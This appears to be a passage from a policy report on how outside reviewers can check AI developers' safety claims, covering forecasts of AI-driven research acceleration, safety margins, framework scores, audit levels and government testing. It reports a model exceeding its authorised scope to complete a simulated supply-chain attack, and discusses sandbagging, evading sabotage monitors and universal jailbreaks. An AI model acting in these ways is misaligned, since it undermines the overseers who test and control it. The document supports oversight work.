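The best check on a forecaster is their record of earlier forecasts. Several forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research in 2026 turned out too low. Mowshowitz mentions the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, and METR's team, who had not expected a substantial one. But forecasts for the biology trial with novices were too high.

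A reviewer should ask for the predictions and ranges that the developer wrote down before training its last few models, and count how often the results fell inside those ranges. Suppose a developer was 90% sure of each of ten ranges, but only five contained the result. If its errors follow a bell curve, it should make its next range about 2.4 times as wide as it otherwise would. Ten results are too few for a precise correction, but they are enough to show that the developer has been overconfident.

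Developers also use tests of earlier models to predict the safety of later ones. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low in 2025, and argued that this judgement would also apply to future models within a stated scope. Stating the scope is good practice because reviewers can see when the claim no longer applies. They can then list what has changed since the tests, such as the training data, the tools the model can use, and how long it works without supervision, and ask for new tests where a change could affect the result. Such predictions are weakest for abilities that appear suddenly. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale as a limitation.

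### How long a safety margin lasts

Developers can allow for uncertain forecasts by staying well below the danger threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model without upgrading its protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

To judge whether a margin is sufficient, a reviewer can convert it into time. If the index rises 14 points a year, a 5-point margin lasts about four months. If progress is twice as fast, it lasts about two months. Because a finished model's score does not rise by itself, this time is roughly how long the developer has before one of its next models reaches the threshold.

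Caputo and colleagues recommend that margins match the possible measurement error and grow as the risks become more severe. The margin should also cover the time needed to prepare safeguards:

margin needed = measurement error + (points gained per year × years needed to prepare)

If the measurement error is 2 points and safeguards take six months to build, a developer needs a margin of 2 + 7 = 9 points at the pace Epoch AI reported in September, or 2 + 14 = 16 points at twice that pace. The 5-point margin required in the table would be too small in either case, unless the developer starts work on the safeguards well before reaching it.

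This formula needs an extra allowance because users may find prompts or tools that make a released model more capable than it was in tests. A general index is also a poor measure of a particular danger, because a model's skill in biology could jump while its overall score rises slowly. The reviewer should therefore set the margin using tests of the dangerous skill itself where they exist, and use the general index mainly to judge how fast capabilities are improving.

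### Safeguards that do not exist yet

A promised safeguard is harder to forecast than a test score, because it depends on research, staff and priorities. When its models reach its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It also plans "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers. The company lists plans like these in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and calls them public goals rather than hard commitments.

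Progress on logging depends mostly on effort, so a reviewer can check it by asking what share of the work the logs already cover. The security research could fail however hard people try, so a reviewer should ask what the developer will do if it fails, and should give more weight to a working version on the current model than to a schedule.

Anthropic promises that when a risk report describes a planned safeguard, the company will either follow the description or report noteworthy deviations. This promise can be checked later, but the check can be slow even for safeguards already in place. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, pointed to the company's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, but it did disclose it and raise its rating of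 the related risk, which is how the reporting should work. Because a company can miss a gap in an existing safeguard for that long, reviewers should be cautious about giving a planned one full credit.

The rule from Campos and colleagues can avoid some of this uncertainty. If the developer may not release the model until the filter stops 99% of expert attempts, the reviewer doesn't need to predict whether the filter will be ready, only whether the developer will keep to the condition when the release date arrives.

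### Anthropic and METR in 2026

Anthropic's assessment of its own pace of research shows how hard forecasts are to judge, even with unusual access. The company's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which applies if Anthropic sees AI capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the pace they would without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

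In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. If the pace of progress doubles, one year brings two years' worth, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81 times.

In a May review, the nonprofit METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. A staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

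Anthropic published its next report in August, covering the period up to 15 July. In the public version, it put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2, so the threshold had not been met. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said it was less confident of this than before. Its best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure much further progress.

The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

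METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" was accurate, but METR thought "roughly 2" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) noted that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The main fault in the August wording was that it presented an uncertain estimate as falling below 2. A difference of 0.03 is far too small to base a decision on when nobody can measure the speed-up that precisely.

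METR published its own estimate the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

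Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

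At 1.1 times the old trend, the imaginary developer's new model would score 174 in September and meet the requirement with a point to spare. At 1.9 times, it would score about 182 and pass the danger threshold. The same data can therefore support either conclusion, depending on choices that a reader of the final forecast might never see.

One way to check a measured trend is to ask whether its supposed cause is large enough to explain it. Cotra (2026) tried this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the private version. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, so better algorithms had to account for it. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still triples each year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for combined growth to reach 81-fold, which is three normal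 years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times (3²) as much work from researchers. Cotra raised this to about 10, because good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive.

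The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because Cotra's assumptions are rough and METR had doubted similar surveys in May. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

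The second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence might increase the risk it describes. But METR's researchers wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that their view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. A reviewer with three weeks instead of eleven might have stopped at one of the earlier views.

### A threshold met by expectation

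While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic twice revised its account of the threshold in its filings to investors. Zinner compared the versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

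The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. This is compatible with the later statement, which concerns the company's direction rather than a single model.

There is a good case for letting expectations count, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced the model, and a company that waits for them to show an acceleration will respond late. But outsiders had little to check. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish, and the filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

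When a company uses a forecast as a reason for more caution, weak evidence is usually acceptable, because the worst result is unnecessary protection. Reviewers should ask for much stronger evidence when a forecast is a reason to go ahead, such as a forecast that a filter will be ready or that a model will stay below a threshold, because an error could leave people exposed to harm.

Anthropic's announcement also moved up the date by which its planned safeguards should be ready. In the filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. A reviewer would want a list of the planned safeguards that shows which ones already work and when the rest are due.

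Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold. It is unclear whether a report on current models would need that review if Anthropic does not think any current model crosses the threshold but expects future models to.

Faster progress also makes reviews go out of date sooner. At the pace Epoch AI reported in September, the index would rise about 3 points during an eleven-week review like METR's. At 1.9 times that pace, it would rise between 5 and 6 points, which is more than the margin in the imaginary developer's plan.

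## The lack of agreed best practice for AI safety

Measuring a knowledge gap requires first deciding what best practice is. The imaginary developer expected its monitor to catch 90% of planted sabotage, which was 5 percentage points short only because the requirement was 95%. A requirement of 85% would have left no gap, and one of 99% would have left a gap of 9 points. GAO took its requirements from companies with a record of successful products. No developer has a comparable record with frontier models, so whoever writes 95% into the plan has to justify that number in some other way.

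### What is missing

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a literature review led from Oxford University, lists 39 unsolved problems across the stages of risk management. Many directly affect release decisions, because they concern which tests are enough, how much risk is tolerable and which safeguards work.

Test results can change when testers phrase their questions slightly differently. Even a test that draws out a model's full ability shows only what the model can do, and developers have little guidance on using that to estimate harm.

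Other industries have figures for tolerable risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which do not include a probability of harm. Many also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. They disagree on the baseline, which may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model.

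The evidence on safeguards is also thin. "Unlearning" methods, which try to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model, usually suppress it, but attackers can restore it with clever prompts or fine-tuning. Removing dangerous material from the training data may work for complex scientific knowledge but seems to work less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A public competition in 2025 collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

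These problems need different remedies. Nobody knows how to make unlearning permanent, so that problem needs research. Several baselines for marginal risk are workable, and more experiments would not show which one to use, so someone has to pick one and persuade others to adopt it. In other cases, developers know the answer but do not act on it. For example, regulators advise developers to leave a safety margin below their thresholds, but developers' frameworks often don't include one.

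Ziosi and colleagues attribute eight of the problems they list to a lack of scientific or technical consensus and 12 to poor application. The other 19 arise because frontier AI does not fit established risk management. The "lack of consensus" group includes both missing science, such as how to make unlearning last, and disagreements that research alone may not settle, such as how much access outside testers should get to a company's secrets. The counts are only a rough guide to where problems are concentrated, because Ziosi and colleagues did not aim for a complete list, and they warn that an area with few listed problems may be one that researchers have explored less.

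### Twelve safety frameworks compared

SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, has tried to measure how far developers are from good practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. It uses 65 criteria based on the work of Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. A framework that does not mention a subject gets 0%, and one that meets the highest standard gets 100%. Saying that the company "may" do something earns a lower score than saying that it "will".

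The study first came out in December 2025. In a version revised in 2026, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer matching the best framework on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median | Best single developer | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
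| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and who can object. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and some AI developers have written similar structures into their frameworks. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has a risk committee of senior managers. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Other developers could copy these arrangements, so the main problem in governance seems to be a failure to apply known practices.

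In risk analysis, a developer that copied all its competitors' best ideas would still score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. This is probably true of some criteria, but others require only a decision. No developer stated the probability of severe harm that it would accept. Measuring that probability is hard, but a company can write down its limit without any new science. It can also set numerical targets for safeguards, such as stopping 99% of attempts to get around them, yet no developer scored above 10% on this criterion. Missing science seems a more likely explanation for the median score of 6% on measures against loss of control.

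The composite may exaggerate what developers have shown to be possible. It takes the highest of twelve scores on every criterion, so it can include scores that are too high by mistake. If all twelve developers deserve 25% on a criterion, and each independently has a 1 in 10 chance of getting 50% by mistake, the composite has a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of showing 50%. Two other researchers checked the scores for consistency, which should have made such mistakes rarer. The composite may also exaggerate because 16 of the 65 best scores came from outside the five leading developers. A company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise soon.

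The study's biggest limitation is that it scored written commitments, so a company would do well with a detailed policy it ignored and badly with a vague policy and careful staff. xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although its framework had promised to share test results. The choice of documents also affects the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in the study, but the website AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

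SaferAI was also not a neutral judge of good practice. Three of the study's researchers had helped write the proposal that the criteria come from. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The top score is also out of date, because it is for Anthropic's May 2025 policy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that no longer commits it to pause on its own, and published a long explanation of the change.

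Even with these limits, the study supports a common criticism that safety frameworks suggest more confidence than the evidence warrants. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that had justified its thresholds by working out that the risk below them is acceptable, although a threshold gives that impression. Ziosi and colleagues have a similar worry about safety cases, which cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of and may create a false sense of safety.

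Vague frameworks may still help a company's staff learn and adjust their approach, and Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks are better suited to this than to outside scrutiny. Vagueness matters most when a regulator or customer treats a framework as proof that the company has its risks under control.

### What "state of the art" means in EU law

Lawmakers can require the "state of the art" instead of listing best practices, but two European documents use this term differently. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems, defines it as a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and "is accepted as good practice in technology". The Commission's earlier request, from 2023, added that the term does not necessarily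 cover research that is still experimental. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of risks and safeguards, quotes the 2023 definition.

The other document is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also accept that the Code should encourage them to advance the state of the art. A more efficient method with equal or better safety results counts as an advance and merits "consideration for wider adoption". This implies that a method can qualify as an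 advance before it is common practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond current industry practice.

Suppose one laboratory publishes a new way to detect sabotage, and it works well in the laboratory's own trials but nobody else has used it. The method is probably too new to count as state of the art under the definition for standards, but a developer that has signed the Code would find it harder to justify ignoring it.

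The two documents cover different products, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can also gain a presumption of compliance by following official European standards. If such a standard uses the definition based on accepted practice, a developer might be able to comply by doing what is already common. The Code also largely lets developers decide how much risk is tolerable, though they have to describe and justify their criteria.

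### Matching the best competitor

A reviewer who needs a standard now could ask developers to match their competitors' best practices. This standard is concrete, and a company can hardly call a practice impossible if a competitor has adopted it. European transport regulators use a related principle, that a new system may not be riskier than the existing state of the art.

The drawback of relying on common practice is that it can itself be negligent. In March 1928, two tugs lost two coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug companies supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

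The ruling concerned a precaution that was cheap and already on sale. Its reasoning would apply to a developer that has no internal auditor because its competitors have none. It would be less useful for judging protection against loss of control, because no developer has a proven precaution that others could buy or copy.

Some developers have written comparisons with competitors into their frameworks. In the policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another company developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little risk. Google DeepMind's current framework, unlike the previous version, lets the company justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a threat.

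A reasonable argument for these clauses is that holding back a dangerous model protects few people if a similar one is already available to everyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Small increases in risk can add up. If every new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, the permitted risk after ten releases is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the original level. Anthropic's clause partly addressed this problem. If the company lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to act. A reviewer could ask every developer that compares its model's risk with that of existing models to report the total risk as well as the added risk.

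The imaginary developer would do well by this standard. If its monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage and no competitor's catches more than 80%, the developer has no gap to close, even if 90% is far too low to be safe.

### Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power

Older industries have standards based on decades of use. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI developers' frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks often left out basic steps in those standards, such as defining risk, justifying thresholds and linking test results to the likelihood and severity of harm.

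The organisational parts of these standards should transfer well. A company needs no new science to separate the managers responsible for a risk from the people who oversee them, or to give its safety staff enough money and time. Companies can also draw on established computer security practice to protect against theft. There is less existing practice to draw on for preventing misuse. In SaferAI's study, the composite scored 74% on security measures and only 40% on safeguards against misuse.

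The methods for analysing accidents are harder to transfer to AI. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers divide a system into parts and list how each part could fail and what would happen if it did. In a fault tree, they start with an accident and work backwards to the failures that could cause it. Both methods are easier to use on a cooling pump, which has one function, than on a general-purpose model whose uses nobody can list in advance. AI also lacks a good record of past failures. Many incident databases rely on voluntary reports and may mostly contain the cases that got the most attention.

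Safety engineers prefer designing a hazard out of a product to adding a guard or a warning label. The closest equivalent for an AI model is keeping dangerous material out of the training data. This has had uneven results, so developers cannot assume that the same preference holds for AI.

Researchers are adapting some of these methods. Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how likely each step is to succeed without AI, and uses test results to estimate how much AI changes the odds. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. A similar model of sabotage could help the imaginary developer decide which kinds of sabotage to plant in its tests. But the model has to rely on expert judgment for any step without data.

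### Relying on expert agreement

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about what developers of very advanced AI should do. The 51 respondents largely agreed. Nearly all thought that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and have third parties audit their models. Many of SaferAI's criteria include practices that these respondents broadly supported.

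Expert agreement can provide a standard before there is much data, and it shows which practices have support beyond a single company. But the survey mostly asked whether developers should adopt a practice, so its answers do not settle how much of it is enough. An expert can support red-teaming without knowing how many hours it should take or how many successful attacks should stop a release. The experts who wanted tests for dangerous capabilities might also disagree about whether the imaginary developer needs 85%, 95% or 99%.

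The survey is three years old, and its 51 respondents, whom the researchers chose to invite, may not represent the field. Experts can also be wrong when they agree. The forecasts for the biology trial were far too high.

Expert agreement has had limited influence on what developers promise. Although nearly all the survey respondents wanted third-party audits, Stelling and colleagues found no framework that commits the company to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audits. Developers are failing to apply a practice that experts already support, so another survey would probably not change much.

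### Limits set by governments

A government could set a limit on harm and leave each developer to show that its model stays below it. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Such a limit gives every developer the same target and lets them change their methods as the science improves. It also means that the company does not make the moral decision about which risks are acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that a company's safety engineers and managers should not make that decision alone, because it should reflect what society as a whole accepts.

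Suppose a government allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model does severe damage through sabotage. Suppose the imaginary developer's model has a 1 in 20 chance of attempting sabotage in a year, that it makes at most one attempt, and that any attempt the monitor misses does severe damage. The monitor then has to catch at least 98% of attempts, because a 1 in 20 chance of an attempt multiplied by a 2% chance of missing it is 1 in 1,000. The developer's 90% would be 8 percentage points short.

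If the chance of an attempt is only 1 in 100, a monitor that catches 90% of attempts just meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, because 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. How far a monitor falls short therefore depends on the chance of an attempt, which developers have no reliable way to estimate. A government can set a limit on tolerable risk, but developers would still need a way to measure that risk.

Experience with released models cannot supply the missing measurement in time. If there have been no accidents in *n* similar and independent trials, the true accident rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing this way that fewer than 1 in 10,000 releases cause a severe accident would require about 30,000 releases without one. Aircraft makers have the same problem, since they cannot fly a new design for three billion hours before selling it. But they can calculate much of the risk from the failure rates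 of parts they have tested, while AI developers have no comparable figures for the parts of a model.

Some harms, such as discrimination or a loss of public trust, are also hard to express as a number. If hacking, biological weapons and sabotage each had a separate limit, a model could be just under all of them and still pose more total risk than the public would accept.

### Whether it is too early for standards

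Since all four substitutes have serious flaws, one could argue for waiting before setting a standard. A standard written now might lock in immature methods. Ziosi and colleagues noted in their 2025 memo that the international standards body ISO reviews its standards every five years. Epoch AI's capability index would rise by 70 points in that time at the pace reported in September. A developer might keep running an outdated test because the standard requires it, and a reviewer might accept the result for the same reason.

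Writing standards also takes a long time. The European Commission replaced its 2023 request for standards partly because the work was significantly delayed. The new request, dated 23 June 2025, gave the standards bodies until 31 August that year.

Waiting to agree on best practice also has a drawback, because each developer then chooses its own standard and can loosen it. In August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments. Google DeepMind's framework had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the next version compared progress only with "historical rates", which is much harder to check. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though both companies may have had good reasons.

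A standard can also specify what a developer has to show without prescribing how. The European Commission's Code partly does this by recognising alternative methods that produce equal or better safety results. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, much more often than ISO reviews its standards.

This answers the objection fairly well for governance, where good practice changes slowly, and for a requirement that developers state how much risk they will accept. It is weaker for tests and safeguards, because reviewers cannot tell whether a new method is at least as good as the existing one without an agreed way to compare them. A standard could instead give each test an expiry date and mark unproven safeguards as experimental, as Gipiškis and colleagues do in their catalogue.

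Reviewers can start by recording where each requirement came from. "Five points short of 95%" means little to a decision-maker who does not know whether the 95% is a competitor's result, an expert's guess or a figure calculated from a limit on harm.

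## What outside reviewers need to see

Even a reviewer who knows exactly what standard a developer should meet may be unable to tell whether the developer meets it. Suppose the imaginary developer reports that its monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage. A reviewer cannot confirm that figure from the report alone. They would need the test records, or the monitor itself and enough time to repeat the test.

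### Five kinds of access

A reviewer with only the published documents can check whether a safety argument is consistent, whether it has obvious holes, and whether the company published what it promised. The reviewer has to take the results on trust, as the team that reviewed DeepMind's scheming case largely had to.

Reviewers can send requests to the finished model and study its answers, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls black-box access. This is enough to test claims about how the public version behaves. If a developer says its filter stops 99% of expert attempts to get help with weapons, and 300 varied attempts all fail, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. Two successes in the first ten attempts would nearly refute the claim, because the chance of that would be below 1 in 200 if the claim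 were true. Both conclusions assume that the reviewer is about as good at these attacks as the experts in the claim.

A refusal doesn't reveal whether the model could have answered. To find out, reviewers need a version without safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model. They can then test an inability argument by measuring how much help an attacker would get after defeating every safeguard. If the developer also lets them fine-tune the model, they can look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

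Internal test records and conversations with staff show how the developer got its results. Suppose a monitor really catches 85% of sabotage attempts. In a test on 100 planted attempts, it has about a 1 in 10 chance of scoring 90% or better by luck. If the developer runs ten such tests on fresh attempts, the chance that at least one reaches 90% is about 65%. A reviewer who sees only the best result can't tell that it was picked from ten, but the full log would show all ten. Staff can also say whether people follow the written release procedure.

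Reviewers with access to a model's internals can examine its weights and activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) for signs that the model recognises a test or is deliberately underperforming. Partial, or "gray-box", access may include some activations and the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. That written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Full access to internals helps only as far as researchers can interpret what they find.

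More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect all its internals, but the download doesn't include a record of how many times the developer ran a test before publishing the score.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors can find mistakes but will probably miss deliberate deception. The table gives the main requirements for each level and the paper's January 2026 estimate of when that level would be feasible.

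| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | Now |
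| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internals, safety cases, samples of logs, incident records, staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; policies that staff ignore | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; all internals, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
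| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records, checks on the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor who looked at the sabotage monitor might report that three weeks of review found no evidence that the 90% figure was wrong. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the tests and check that the tested model is the one people are using. At AAL-3, auditors would watch later tests and major decisions as they happen, and someone other than the developer would have to pay them. AAL-4 borrows from arms control treaty verification. Brundage and colleagues think it may eventually be necessary for an agreement between the US and China on AI safety.

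The higher levels cover the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading about the rest of the company. A company may have a well-protected public product and a stronger internal model with fewer restrictions. It may also loosen a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the audit. Attackers who steal the weights can bypass the public product's safeguards.

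Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, though they are very uncertain, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

The levels describe how thorough a review was but don't give the probability that an argument is wrong. Many of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits. That is no reason to dismiss the scheme, but its cost would be easier to justify if someone showed that AAL-2 audits find serious problems that AAL-1 audits miss.

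### What the government institutes have tested

The UK's AI Security Institute has more experience with early access than most reviewers. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that the institute tests models with many of the public restrictions removed and gives its findings to the developers, but cannot approve or ban a model.

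The institute's early published tests covered two models from 2024. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed other models in biological research, but that testers found several ways around its safeguards. They judged OpenAI's o1 roughly comparable overall to a reference model, GPT-4o.

In later tests, the institute's testers took longer to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The time needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government. The testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. These results support a developer's claim that its safeguards have improved, but not a claim that they will stop a patient expert.

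The institute has also tested whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its instructions. In simulated security tests with no real targets, Astra went beyond the authorised task and completed an attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The rate fell substantially when the testers told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope. A developer could use this result to write safer instructions, but it would also have to consider users who write vague ones.

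All this access depends on voluntary agreements. In September 2026, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. According to press reports that month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. In October, a British minister said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name every model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A developer that wants an outside review may therefore be unable to arrange one in time for reasons unrelated to the reviewer.

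The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. The announcement does not separate tests done before release from those done after, and it gives no dates, time limits or findings for individual models.

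Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is probably the best argument for such reviews. But outsiders learn little from a count of evaluations, since 40 quick checks and 40 thorough ones would look the same. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic objected that the British and American institutes use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

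### METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report

The clearest public record of a reviewer and a developer arguing over evidence concerns *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low. People were already using both models when METR reviewed the report, so the review could not affect the decision to release them.

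METR began its review on 20 August and published it on 28 October. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by an internal team, and sample data from its alignment tests. Anthropic also filled in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability.

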